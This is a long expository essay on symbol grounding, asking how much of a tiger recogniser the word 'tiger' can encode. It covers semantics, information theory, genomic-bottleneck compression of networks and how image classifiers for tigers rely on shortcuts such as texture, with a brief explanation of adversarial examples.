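# Can the word "tiger" encode a way of recognising tigers? Symbol grounding and machine concepts

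## The word, the concept and the animals

Symbol grounding is the connection between a symbol, such as a word on a page or a token in a computer program, and what the symbol is about. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers all study it, often using ordinary nouns such as "tiger". The word is a string of five characters. A person who can recognise a tiger in poor light, half hidden by a bush, has much more than the string. They have eyes, a visual system and years of learning, which together let them distinguish tigers from other orange things. How much of this ability is in the string, and how much of it does a machine have if it prints the string or sorts photographs under it?

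The string, the category, the concept and the recogniser are four different things. The string is t-i-g-e-r, which a typesetter can set without knowing anything about tigers. The category is the animals, including those nobody has ever seen. The concept is whatever a mind or machine uses to sort tigers, draw conclusions about them and talk about them. A zookeeper's concept, for example, includes the belief that an open cage door is dangerous. The recogniser is a mechanism that takes sensory input, such as an image, and classifies it as showing a tiger or not. A camera in a nature reserve that alerts the ranger whenever a tiger walks past contains a recogniser but very little else, and has no information about what tigers eat.

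Not everyone uses "concept" this way. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), psychologists tend to mean internal representations such as images and stereotypes, logicians tend to mean sets of real and possible objects, and philosophers of mind have proposed inferential rules and discrimination abilities, among other things. The standard view in cognitive science is now that concepts are mental representations (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). If a concept were just an ability to discriminate, anything that could tell tigers from non-tigers would have the concept, including the ranger's camera. The looser usage avoids this by allowing that a recogniser may be one part of a concept, and that a person who has only read about tigers may have the rest.

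The word "tiger" is linked to the concept and the animals by convention. *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) draws on the distinction between icons, indices and symbols made by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. An icon refers by similarity, as a drawing of a tiger does. An index refers through a physical or temporal connection, as a pawprint in mud does. A symbol refers only by agreement. Nothing in the shape or sound of "tiger" resembles the animal, and the Malay word "harimau" works just as well. A tracker who knew no English would therefore learn almost nothing from the word, though they could learn something from the pawprint.

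Fluent speakers rarely notice this, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and essayist, offers a reason in *Feel the Meaning*, on the site Read the Sequences. When someone shouts "tiger", a listener who first had to work out which category the speaker associates with the word would be eaten before finishing. Natural selection should therefore favour a very short path from hearing the word to activating the concept. Because listeners notice no step in between, the meaning feels like a property of the word itself. The evolutionary explanation is only a plausible story, but the feeling is familiar, and it weakens for anyone who starts to learn a foreign language.

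*The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) points out that children surely have the concept of "mother" long before they know the word. The paper sketches a mind with two cooperating systems, one for concepts and one for word symbols. When someone sees a peach, the concept system settles into a state it has learned for peaches, which primes related concepts such as fruit, sweet and round. The word system needs that help to settle on "peach", whose neighbours include similar-sounding words such as "punch" and "pinch". This is a proposal about how minds might work, but the concept of a tiger is indeed close to that of a lion, while the word "tiger" is close to "tighter".

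### Intension and extension

Logicians distinguish a word's extension from its intension. The extension of "tiger" is the set of things the word applies to, and its intension is, roughly, what the word means. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap chose these two terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* lists other pairs for much the same contrast, including John Stuart Mill's "denotation" and "connotation" and Gottlob Frege's "reference" and "sense", as they are translated into English. Two expressions can have the same extension but different intensions. "Tiger" and "member of the largest living species of cat" pick out the same animals, but a competent speaker might not know that.

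The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* recounts how Carnap's work led to what philosophers now call possible-worlds semantics, where a possible world is a complete way things might have been. Lecture notes from Ohio State University define the intension of an expression as the set of possible worlds that satisfy it. That definition suits a sentence such as "there are wild tigers in Scotland". For a noun such as "tiger", the intension is instead a function that takes a possible world *w* and returns the set of things that are tigers in *w*. The extension is the value of that function for the actual world. The function isn't in anyone's head, so it has no size in neurons, and it is the same for every speaker who means the same thing by the word.

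Yudkowsky uses the terms in a more biological sense. In *Extensions and Intensions* (2008), also on Read the Sequences, he wrote that the intension of his "tiger" concept is the neural pattern in his temporal cortex that inspects the signal from his visual cortex and determines whether it is a tiger. The extension is everything he calls a tiger. His intension is therefore a recogniser. Unlike the logician's function, it belongs to one brain, can change with experience, and can go wrong.

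If the extension is everything he *calls* a tiger, as in his version, then it includes a large stuffed toy that fools him at dusk, and he has made no mistake. But the toy is not in the category, which contains only tigers. A recogniser needs a standard it can fail to meet, and that standard must come from something other than its own judgements.

This problem does not affect Yudkowsky's point that definitions are usually "treasure maps, not treasure". A verbal definition can't give the listener the speaker's neural pattern, because the pattern is too large to put into words. If the speaker points at one tiger and says "tiger", the listener may think the word means a dangerous animal, a male tiger or a yellow thing. If the speaker describes a dangerous yellow-black striped animal without pointing, the listener may picture giant hornets. Combining words and examples narrows the possibilities,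 but the speaker is still only giving instructions for a concept that the listener's brain has to build.

He borrows his best example from Peirce, who was unimpressed by textbooks that define lithium as the element of atomic weight about 7 and instead gave a recipe for obtaining it. The reader searches among hard, brittle, insoluble minerals for one that tinges a flame crimson, then grinds, fuses and dissolves it, purifies what remains and passes a current through it. This produces a globule of lithium, a pinkish silvery metal that floats on gasoline. But the reader must already be able to recognise crimson, and must find the mineral outside the text. A field guide to big cats similarly relies on its readers knowing stripes by sight. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared having only words to explain other words to learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary.

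Yudkowsky gives no figure for "too large", and his claim is about what one person can tell another. A much longer string, given to a machine built to use it, might do better.

### Renaming the tiger

Programmers can also fall for the illusion that a word contains its meaning. In the 1970s some AI programs stored knowledge in semantic networks, diagrams in which named nodes stand for things and named links stand for the relations between them. The AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised the practice in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). One of his examples was a node called HAPPINESS joined by an IS-A link to a node called STATE-OF-MIND. An English speaker reads this as saying that happiness is a state of mind, but the program contains only two names and a link.

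McDermott's test, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences), is to replace key names with gensyms, which are arbitrary computer-generated labels, and see whether the programmer still admires the system. IS-A(HAPPINESS,STATE-OF-MIND), for example, becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS,G1073), which already looks less impressive. Yudkowsky goes further and replaces every name, including that of the link, IS-A, which leaves G1071(G1072,G1073). Nobody can then tell whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers, and he adds that the deleted names "don't grow back". Renaming the link is a fair extension of the test, because McDermott spent three pages on the abuse of "is a" alone, according to a summary by Ireson-Paine that shares McDermott's title.

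The same test can be applied to tigers. Suppose a program stores IS-A(TIGER,CAT) and EATS(TIGER,DEER), and answers "deer" when someone asks what tigers eat. If all the names are consistently replaced with gensyms, the program runs exactly as before, but it becomes harder for a reader to understand. The test measures how much of the meaning the reader had been supplying.

A renamed system can still have meaning of its own, if something besides the names ties its node to tigers. People recognise tigers with neurons, which carry no English labels. Yudkowsky gives the example of beavers. Someone who has watched a beaver chew through a log can recognise the next one even without a word for it, while someone who has only heard facts about "beavers" may not. A network of two nodes has nothing comparable once the names are gone. In a very large network, the pattern of relations might be enough to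 work out the names, and researchers have since run experiments to test this.

McDermott called such labels "wishful mnemonics". In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) quotes another of his examples, a main program loop called UNDERSTAND, which he would rename G0034. She finds the same habit widespread in later AI. Researchers name benchmarks after skills such as reading comprehension, and when machines exceed the human score, headlines say that computers read better than people. She objects that many of those tests allow statistical shortcuts that produce right answers without the skill. The label "tiger" on an image classifier's output deserves the same suspicion, because an engineer chose it and it doesn't show what the classifier responds to.

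### Two machines with a row for "tiger"

An image classifier takes a picture and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. The picture arrives as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. The network passes these through a series of feature layers, each of which combines the numbers from the layer before according to stored weights. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to textures and parts of objects. The last feature layer yields a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the picture; call it **f**. At the end stands a table with one row of weights for each class. To score the class "tiger", the network multiplies each number in **f** by the matching weight in the tiger row, adds up the products and adds a constant:

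score(tiger) = **w**(tiger) · **f** + b(tiger)

A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the correct labels of a large set of photographs and adjusts the weights in both the feature layers and the final table to make the correct class more probable.

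The recogniser is the whole path from pixels to score, since the tiger row is useless without the layers that compute **f**. The string "tiger" appears only in a list that translates row numbers into English for the user. If we change that entry to G1073, the classifier sorts photographs exactly as before. Anyone with a stack of animal photographs can then roughly recover the name by feeding them in and seeing which ones raise the score of G1073, though they might choose "orange stripes" instead of "tiger".

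A language model starts from text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the standard design, the transformer, in which a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. Tokens may be words, punctuation marks or fragments. In the paper's example, "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness", or 359, 71 and 66291. A common word such as "tiger" often gets its own token. So a language model begins by replacing every word with codes, as McDermott recommended doing with a few.

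The model then uses each number to look up a vector, whose values are learned in training. Keller and Eisenmann suggest thinking of each vector as encoding a token's potential meanings. A series of attention blocks adds information from earlier text to each vector. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both sport and animals, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" occurs earlier in the passage. The vector for "Tiger" presumably changes in a similar way after a paragraph about golf. A final layer and a softmax turn the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. During training, the model predicts the next token over vast amounts of text, and its weights are adjusted to make the actual next token more probable.

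The last step has the same form as the classifier's. The model multiplies a row of weights for the "tiger" token by a vector to get a score. In the classifier, the vector comes from the pixels of a photograph, and sometimes a tiger stood in front of the camera. In a text-only model, which is trained without images, sound or action, the vector comes from earlier words, such as "the largest of the living cats is the". A high score there means that the word "tiger" is likely to come next, which doesn't require a tiger to be present.

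This description covers only a model's basic training. Developers then tune models on instructions and on human ratings of their answers, and many current models are multimodal, meaning they also take in images, converted into tokens. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls "just autocomplete" a misconception because the phrase confuses the training objective with the deployed system, which may include tools. Keller and Eisenmann likewise deny that a simple objective implies mere memorisation. They are right that "it predicts the next word" describes a task and leaves open what a network had to learn to do it well. It also leaves open whether anything the network learned is about tigers.

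### Four questions in one

Whether "tiger" encodes a way of recognising tigers is several questions in one. The first is about capacity, or how much information a string can hold and how much a recogniser would need. These are quantities, so one can study them without deciding what any word means. Another is about how well a system recognises tigers, which one can test by showing it pictures with and without tigers and counting its errors.

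Reference is the relation between a word, or an internal state, and the thing it is about, and it does not obviously depend on performance. A child who believes that wild tigers live in Africa has a false belief about tigers, which she could hardly have if her word did not refer to them. There may be limits to how wrong someone can be about a thing and still refer to it. Yudkowsky cites the philosopher Donald Davidson for the view that someone who thinks "beavers" live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds has no beliefs about beavers, true or false. Understanding is the hardest of the four to define. It includes what a system can infer, explain and do with a word, and some philosophers would add that the word must mean something to the system itself.

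A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. The ranger's camera recognises tigers well, but few people would say it understands them. A disk that stores the weights of the camera's network holds the information, yet recognises nothing until a computer runs the network. A text-only model can write a competent page on how tigers hunt, and two readers who accept every sentence in it may still disagree about whether the model's word "tiger" refers to anything.

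## How much a five-character string can hold

How much information a string can carry depends on how many other strings could have been used instead. The usual unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. The capacity of a five-character string therefore depends on how many characters there are to choose from.

Unicode, the standard that most computers use for text, assigns a number to every character. According to the Unicode Consortium's *UTF-8, UTF-16, UTF-32 & BOM*, these numbers run from 0 to 1,114,111, and the consortium has ruled out extending the range. One storage format uses 2,048 of them in pairs, and these don't represent characters themselves, which leaves 1,112,064. The base-2 logarithm of 1,112,064 is about 20.1, so one character can carry about 20.1 bits and five can carry about 100. The word "tiger" is one of about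 1.7 × 10³⁰ possible five-character strings.

This upper limit is generous because most of the numbers have no character yet. The Unicode Consortium (2026) counted 172,808 encoded characters when it released version 18.0 in September, and a string of five drawn from those can hold about 87 bits. UTF-8, the most common storage format, uses one eight-bit byte for each plain English letter, as the older ASCII code did, so "tiger" takes up 40 bits on a disk. Someone who already knew that the string was five lowercase letters would need only 23.5 bits to pick it out from the 11,881,376 possibilities. These figures differ because each assumes a different set of alternatives, and none of them measures how much information the word carries about tigers.

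A recogniser takes up far more space. ResNet-50 is a widely used image classifier with a thousand classes. The *resnet50* documentation page for PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, lists 25,557,032 trained numbers and a file size of 97.8 megabytes. At 32 bits each, the numbers take up 818 million bits, about eight million times what five characters can hold.

All thousand classes share most of this network. The only part specific to one class, such as tiger, is a single row in the final table. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, the last feature layer outputs 512 × 4 = 2,048 numbers, so each class needs 2,048 weights and one constant. These take up about 8 kilobytes, or 65,568 bits, which is still about 650 times what five characters can hold.

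A smaller file might work just as well, though. PyTorch also offers a "quantized" ResNet-50, which stores the weights as coarser, rounded values. Its file is 25.0 megabytes, and its top answer on the standard test is right 80.3% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the full version. That file would still have to shrink two-million-fold to fit in five characters.

### Containing, selecting and instructing

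Even so, a programmer can obtain a working ResNet-50 by typing seven characters. PyTorch's function for building the network accepts the string "DEFAULT", which is 56 bits in ASCII, then fetches and loads a file holding 818 million bits of trained weights.

A string can yield a recogniser in at least three ways. It can contain one, select one that the decoder already holds, or instruct the decoder to build one from data. The decoder is whatever system turns the string into a working recogniser, such as a computer or a reader's brain. PyTorch's page on ResNet-50 has an example of each.

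The file of weights is a string, and it contains a recogniser. The computer must supply the code that arranges the numbers into layers and does the arithmetic, but that code is short and contains nothing about animals except a list of category names. The same code sorts mushrooms if someone loads weights trained on photographs of mushrooms, so whatever distinguishes a tiger detector from a mushroom detector is in the file.

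"DEFAULT" selects a recogniser. PyTorch offers an older and a newer set of weights for ResNet-50, and "DEFAULT" picks the newer. Choosing between two sets takes one bit. The weights themselves, 818 million bits, were on a server before the programmer typed anything. For ResNet-18, a smaller network with only one set of weights, the same string fetches a different file, because the result depends on which weights the library's maintainers have assigned to the name.

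The tiger emoji works in the same way. It is a single character, number 128,005, which the consortium added to Unicode in 2010. Codepoints' *U+1F405 Tiger* lists its UTF-8 encoding as four bytes, F0 9F 90 85. Those 32 bits contain no picture of a tiger. A phone shows one because its font has a drawing stored under the character's number, and a phone with a different font shows a different tiger. Screen-reading software looks up the same number in a list of names and says "tiger" aloud. If a program decodes the four bytes using an older encoding, it displays unrelated symbols. The emoji selects a drawing, which can't recognise anything. A person who sees the drawing and thinks of tigers makes a further selection in their own brain.

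Hearing the word "tiger" is mostly selection too, at least for an adult English speaker. If the listener knows 30,000 words, 15 bits are enough to pick one of them. The listener already had the ability to recognise tigers, and the word selects nothing for someone who has never learned it.

A training recipe gives instructions for producing the weights, and PyTorch links to the one used for each set. The recipe is tiny compared with the weights, because most of the information comes from the labelled photographs used in training. The choice of recipe still affects accuracy, since PyTorch's older one produced a network that is right 76.1% of the time, and its newer one produced a network of the same size that is right 80.9% of the time. But neither recipe would be much use without labelled photographs, just as Peirce's lithium recipe would be little use without the mineral.

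Real cases often mix these. Suppose a programmer types "tiger" into an image search, downloads the results and trains a classifier on them. The word selects the photographs, and the training program turns them into a recogniser, but much of the information about which photographs show tigers comes from the people who captioned them. Some networks can turn a typed word directly into a row of classifier weights. In both cases, typing five characters produces a working recogniser, but the characters themselves contain almost none of the information in it.

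### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity is a way of making "how much was in it" precise. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed it in the 1960s, and Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently. The complexity of an object *x* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program *p* that makes a given computer *U* output *x* and stop:

K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

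A file that repeats "tiger" a million times takes up 40 million bits, but a one-line program can print it, so its complexity is low. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than *n* bits, too few to produce all 2ⁿ strings of length *n*.

No program can calculate K_U(x) for every *x*. People can establish an upper bound by finding a short program that outputs *x*, but they can rarely prove that no shorter one exists.

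The definition mentions a particular computer or programming language, and a program that is short in one may be long in another. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. If *U* is universal, meaning that it can simulate any other computer, then for every computer *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for all *x*,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof works by putting an interpreter that makes *U* behave like *V* in front of the shortest program for *x* on *V*. The result is a program for *x* on *U* that is longer by *c*, the length of the interpreter. This length depends on the two computers but not on *x*.

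The conditional form, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when given *y*. Let *x* be the ResNet-50 weights. Without *y*, K(x) is at most the length of the file plus a small constant, since a program can include the file and print it. If *y* is PyTorch's collection of weights, a few bits are enough to select the right file. If *y* is the set of training photographs, the training program and its random starting numbers are enough, provided the run is exactly repeatable. So containing, selecting and instructing differ in what the decoder has before the string arrives.

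### Can any string encode anything?

We can easily build a decoder with a single rule that outputs the ResNet-50 weights when given "tiger". On this decoder, "tiger" is a 40-bit code for a tiger recogniser. But another decoder could output the same weights when given "zebra" or a blank space. If every string encodes everything on some decoder, then it seems trivial that "tiger" can encode a way of recognising tigers.

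The standard reply is to count the decoder's own length. A program for *x* can first build a decoder *D* and then hand it the short string, so

K(x) ≤ K(D) + K(x | D) + c

If the shortest description of the weights is 100 million bits long and the string contributes 40 of them, the decoder has to contribute nearly all the rest, so moving information from the string to the decoder doesn't reduce the total. The rule-following decoder supplies its share crudely, by storing the whole file.

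This reply is good but has a small gap, because the decoder's length also has to be measured in some language. The mathematics allows us to choose a computer that has the ResNet-50 weights built into its hardware. That computer is still universal, and the weights have a very short program on it. The invariance theorem applies here too, but its constant would be enormous.

The constant between ordinary programming languages, chosen before anyone considered the weights, is the length of an interpreter, which is small compared with a 98-megabyte file. So it is reasonable to say, without specifying the language, that a large network contains a lot of information. This is much less reasonable for a 40-bit string. Almost any interpreter is longer than that, so the complexity of "tiger" on its own depends mainly on the choice of language.

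Counting the whole decoder toward one word would also overstate what that word adds, because the decoder serves many words. An English speaker's visual system helps with "tiger", "zebra" and thousands of other nouns. In ResNet-50, once the feature layers are in place, adding a class takes a row of weights of about 8 kilobytes, provided the existing features are good enough to distinguish it. That is a better estimate of what "tiger" adds than the size of the whole network, but it is still far more than the word can hold.

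### A short code for a large network

Biology offers a decoder that nobody designed for the purpose. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out that many animals have elaborate abilities at or soon after birth. Rats, for example, innately fear the smell of foxes, so a rat's genome must somehow lead to a kind of fox recogniser. They estimate that the human genome holds on the order of 10⁹ bits, while a list of the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵, far too many for the genome to contain. They conclude that the genome specifies rules for wiring, and they set out to find rules compact enough to fit through this "genomic bottleneck" that still produce a working network.

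One artificial network, the p-network (for phenotype), does the task, such as reading handwritten digits. A much smaller one, the g-network (for genome), generates the p-network's weights. Every neuron in the p-network has a label of ones and zeros. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. For the digit task, the p-network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and 800 neurons in its middle layer, so the g-network runs 627,200 times to fill in the first layer of weights.

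Training alternates between the p-network and the g-networks. The p-network is trained on 10,000 images, which improves its weights. The g-networks, one for each group of weights, are then trained to reproduce the improved weights, which they do imperfectly because they are so small. The weights they generate become the p-network's starting point for the next round. After 500 rounds, Shuvaev and colleagues test a p-network with weights straight from the g-networks, without training it on any images. Guessing would give 10% correct on either of these image tasks.

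| Task | Numbers in the p-network | Numbers in the g-networks | Compression | Correct with no practice | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

On the video game BeamRider, the method kept nearly all of the trained performance at about 3,500-fold compression. As a check, Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights in the digit network, which kept their values but changed their positions, and accuracy fell to chance. The g-networks had therefore captured where the weights go, not just which sizes of weight are common.

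The compressed code was also useful for images other than the original photographs. A network generated from the CIFAR-10 code learned to read house numbers as quickly as one that started from the full CIFAR-10 weights, although the code had 92 times fewer numbers. But a code for handwritten digits gave no advantage on pictures of clothes, and slowed learning somewhat.

Some of the compression is probably possible because the p-networks have more weights than they need. Shuvaev and colleagues note that pruning, a standard technique, can remove 90% of a network's weights with little loss. Their ratios also compare only numbers of parameters, leaving out the program that labels the neurons and runs the g-networks. For the photographs, they fixed in advance a layout of layers suited to images. By the rule about counting decoders, both the program and the layout belong in the total. But the program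 is short and general enough to work for digits, photographs and games, so it can't contain the answers as the one-rule decoder does.

The g-networks can be so small in large part because they can produce any set of weights that works, rather than one particular set. The shortest description of a given network may be very long, while another network that does the job nearly as well has a short one. The smallest code in the table has 613 numbers, which at 32 bits each is 19,616 bits, or a little under a thousand Unicode characters. A string of a thousand characters can therefore contain a modest recogniser of handwritten digits. That is about 200 times as long as a five-character string, and digits are much easier to recognise than tigers.

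In this model, one code always produces the same network, so *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), from the same laboratory, calls it the "deterministic genomic bottleneck". *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a stochastic successor, whose code specifies a range of probable values for each connection, with the actual value set by chance. Two networks grown from the same code will differ, as identical twins' brains do. The detail that chance adds to the finished network carries no information about the task.

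Later work has applied the idea to networks with memory. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, built networks from a chain of identical modules that read a sequence of ones and zeros. In one task, the network must work out whether the last *n* digits contain an odd or even number of ones, for every *n* up to a limit *N*. Each increase in *N* adds a module and a block of connections. Training these connections directly requires a number of parameters that grows as *N* × *M*², where *M* is the number of neurons per module. When a small g-network generates the connections instead, the number of parameters hardly grows with *N*.

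The generated networks also tolerated random changes to their weights better when the modules were small. However, the g-network supplies only the connections between modules. The connections that read out the answers still need ordinary training, so this code produces less of the finished network than the code for digits does.

*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) grows networks from a compact genome through simulated development. It reports an 8.4-fold "competence advantage" over random wiring. The comparison is rather weak, as noted in the paper. Only 65 of the randomly wired networks were competent, their weights followed a different distribution, and there was no test against other compact codes. The result supports the claim that a short code can favour useful wiring, but it doesn't show that this particular code is the reason.

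Five characters are far too few to contain anything like ResNet-50, but with a suitable decoder they can select a recogniser or help to build one. Doing so doesn't give the string a meaning. For example, "DEFAULT" yields a working classifier for a thousand categories, including goldfish, but the word "default" doesn't mean goldfish.

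## What an image classifier for tigers responds to

The ResNet-50 that "DEFAULT" fetches has a thousand classes, one of which is "tiger". The classes come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that includes about 1,300 of tigers for training. Each weight in the tiger row makes one of the network's 2,048 features count for or against "tiger". A feature that is high for black stripes on orange probably has a positive weight in that row, and one that is high for furniture legs a negative weight.

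The other 999 scores matter just as much. Suppose a photograph scores 9 for "tiger", 7 for "tiger cat" (another ImageNet class), 4 for "zebra" and 0 for everything else. Softmax gives

P(tiger) = e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁷ + e⁴ + 997) ≈ 8,103 / 10,251 ≈ 0.79

The 997 is the total for the remaining classes, which each contribute e⁰ = 1. "Tiger cat" gets 11% and "zebra" about half a percent. Subtracting 5 from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because every term shrinks by the same factor. So the 79% measures how far "tiger" is ahead of the other classes on the list, not the chance that a tiger is there.

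The network also assigns every image to one of its classes. ImageNet's thousand classes don't include giraffes, so a network trained on them always labels a giraffe as something else. A programmer can discard labels with a probability below some threshold, say 70%, but the network often gives high probabilities to unfamiliar objects too.

### Tigers on a camera trap

Conservationists use image classifiers to sort pictures from camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras usually fixed to trees. A survey can produce millions of pictures. Birch and Morris (2026), in *Where wild things roam*, describe SpeciesNet, a free Google system trained on more than 65 million images that sorts such pictures into 2,498 categories.

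According to its documentation, Google's *SpeciesNet* (2024) starts with a separate network called MegaDetector, which looks for animals, people and vehicles and draws a box around each. The program usually then crops the image to each box and passes the crop to the classifier, which returns its five best labels with scores. The labels include "blank" and broader groups such as the cat family, so the choice is less forced than ImageNet's. If no species scores high enough, the program moves up the taxonomy to a group that does, and if no group does, it returns "unknown".

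Users can also tell the program which country a picture comes from, which stops it from identifying kangaroos in England. For the same reason, it would presumably label a tiger that had escaped from an English zoo as some sort of cat. The rule prevents many mistakes, but it relies on information about where tigers usually live, which isn't in the picture.

Birch and Morris report that SpeciesNet finds 99.4% of the images that contain animals when tested on camera-trap projects held back from training. It names a species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names are correct, so roughly 78% of animals get the right species name. These figures are averages over a very wide range of animals, and those for tigers could be higher or lower. *To crop or not to crop* (Ahumada, Beery and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the system, warns that such tools are less accurate outside the ecosystems they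 were trained on.

TrailGuard AI is closer to the ranger's camera. *Mitigating human–wildlife conflict and monitoring endangered tigers* (Dertien, Negi and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-month trial of 12 units in a forest corridor in central India in 2022. The tiger detector runs inside the camera and sends a picture to a phone in well under a minute. Its developers trained it on three-dimensional computer renderings of animals and validated it on real camera-trap photographs. It detected tigers on 61 occasions, with a median probability of 0.9883. This probability is the detector's own score for its detections. Dertien and colleagues call it "high accuracy", but it doesn't measure the share of alarms that were right or the share of passing tigers that the detector caught.

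When they deliberately set the threshold very low, the tiger detector also reported leopards and sloth bears. These animals evidently raise the tiger score, though less than tigers do. The detector scores how closely an animal resembles a tiger, and whoever sets the threshold decides which animals count as "tiger".

### Fingers, skin and noise

A classifier can be right for reasons that have little to do with the animal. Willison's *When data is messy* gives the example of the tench, a freshwater fish with its own ImageNet class. When researchers worked out which pixels counted most towards "tench", they found human fingers against a green background, because most of the training photographs showed anglers holding up their catch. Nothing in training penalised this, because fingers were good evidence of tench in that collection.

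Camera-trap classifiers can also learn to rely on backgrounds, because a fixed camera photographs the same bushes thousands of times. *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019) reports much better results with cropped animals than with whole pictures, probably because cropping removes the background. Ahumada and colleagues found the same on a much larger scale. Cropping raised their average F1 score across all classes by around 25%. The F1 score accounts for both missed animals and false alarms. But cropping can't remove every incidental cue, such as the light at the hour when an animal is active.

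To find out whether a classifier relies on scenery, researchers can test it on pictures from locations that were not in its training data. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) notes that an earlier group had reached 94.9% accuracy on pictures from the Serengeti, but that no previous study had shown results for such locations. A network could have learned some of the scenery and still got that score.

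*Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images* (Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which wrong labels led to a correct conclusion. The researchers trained classifiers on pictures from Kenya and from Bardia, in Nepal, then checked whether ecologists would draw the same conclusions from the networks' labels as from experts' labels. The experts' labels showed that sambar, a large deer, were more widespread inside Bardia National Park than on unprotected land. A ResNet-50 trained on all the data missed this, but some networks trained on deliberately damaged data appeared to find it. Those networks were worse at recognising sambar and mistook more kinds of animal for them, so Bevan and colleagues concluded that false positives probably produced the pattern. An ecologist who saw only the final result would have thought these networks were better at tracking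 sambar.

Texture is a subtler shortcut, because it belongs to the animal. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that each combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed the images to people and to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the family that includes ResNet-50. The people saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose from 16 categories, which did not include tigers.

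Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant, with a probability of 63.9%. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images were hard for everyone, but the gap between people and ResNet-50 is too large to be explained by that difficulty or by leaving out the answers that matched neither.

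Texture alone may be enough to classify ImageNet images. Geirhos and colleagues discuss networks that can use only small patches of an image, not how the patches fit together. One such network used patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which could contain a stripe or two but hardly a whole tiger. It still had the right class among its top five answers 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

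They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the shapes but made the textures useless as evidence, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% for the original. Both networks had the same design, so much of the bias must have come from the photographs.

Later networks answer more like people on this test. A reader's comment on the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a figure of 87% shape answers for ViT-22B, a very large image model that Google researchers described in 2023. Another reader reasonably asks whether size alone caused this or whether the developers were also trying to reduce texture bias. The figure shows that a strong texture bias isn't inevitable, but we can't infer from it how strong the bias is in an ordinary classifier in 2026. SpeciesNet, for example, is still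 a convolutional network, though its training pictures are very different from ImageNet's.

Adversarial examples are images that someone has altered slightly to fool a network. Training calculates how to adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. An attacker does the same calculation for the pixels, but changes them to increase the loss. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that people may not notice the change, while the network becomes extremely confident in a nonsensical class.

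An image made to fool one network often fools others too, and sometimes in the same way, which suggests that the error is more than a glitch. The essay describes an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that suggests why this happens. They trained a network only on altered images, such as photographs of birds altered so that a network would take them for bicycles, and labelled "bicycle". The network then did well on ordinary photographs of birds and bicycles. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that go with bicycles in ordinary photographs, though no human would use them to recognise one. A tiger classifier may rely on patterns of this kind as well as on stripes.

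One defence is to train on the attacks. The essay gives the version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in which the algorithm looks for weights θ that solve

min_θ average of [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *L* the loss and δ an alteration no larger than ε. The inner part finds the alteration within that limit that increases the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

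According to the essay, Guy Gaziv and colleagues then attacked networks trained in this way, using alterations of up to size 30 on a scale where two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. People who saw the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds also changed their answers, whereas random alterations of the same size did not change their answers. So these networks responded to something much closer to what people respond to, at least at a glance. However, networks that resist one kind of attack may still be fooled by another.

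### Odd tigers and false tigers

The table lists tigers that look unusual and things that look like tigers but aren't. Its verdicts are predictions, based on the experiments above, for a network with ImageNet's classes. Biologists classify animals by ancestry, so a tiger with an unusual coat is still a tiger. Whether the word "tiger" has to follow the biologists' classification is a question about natural kinds.

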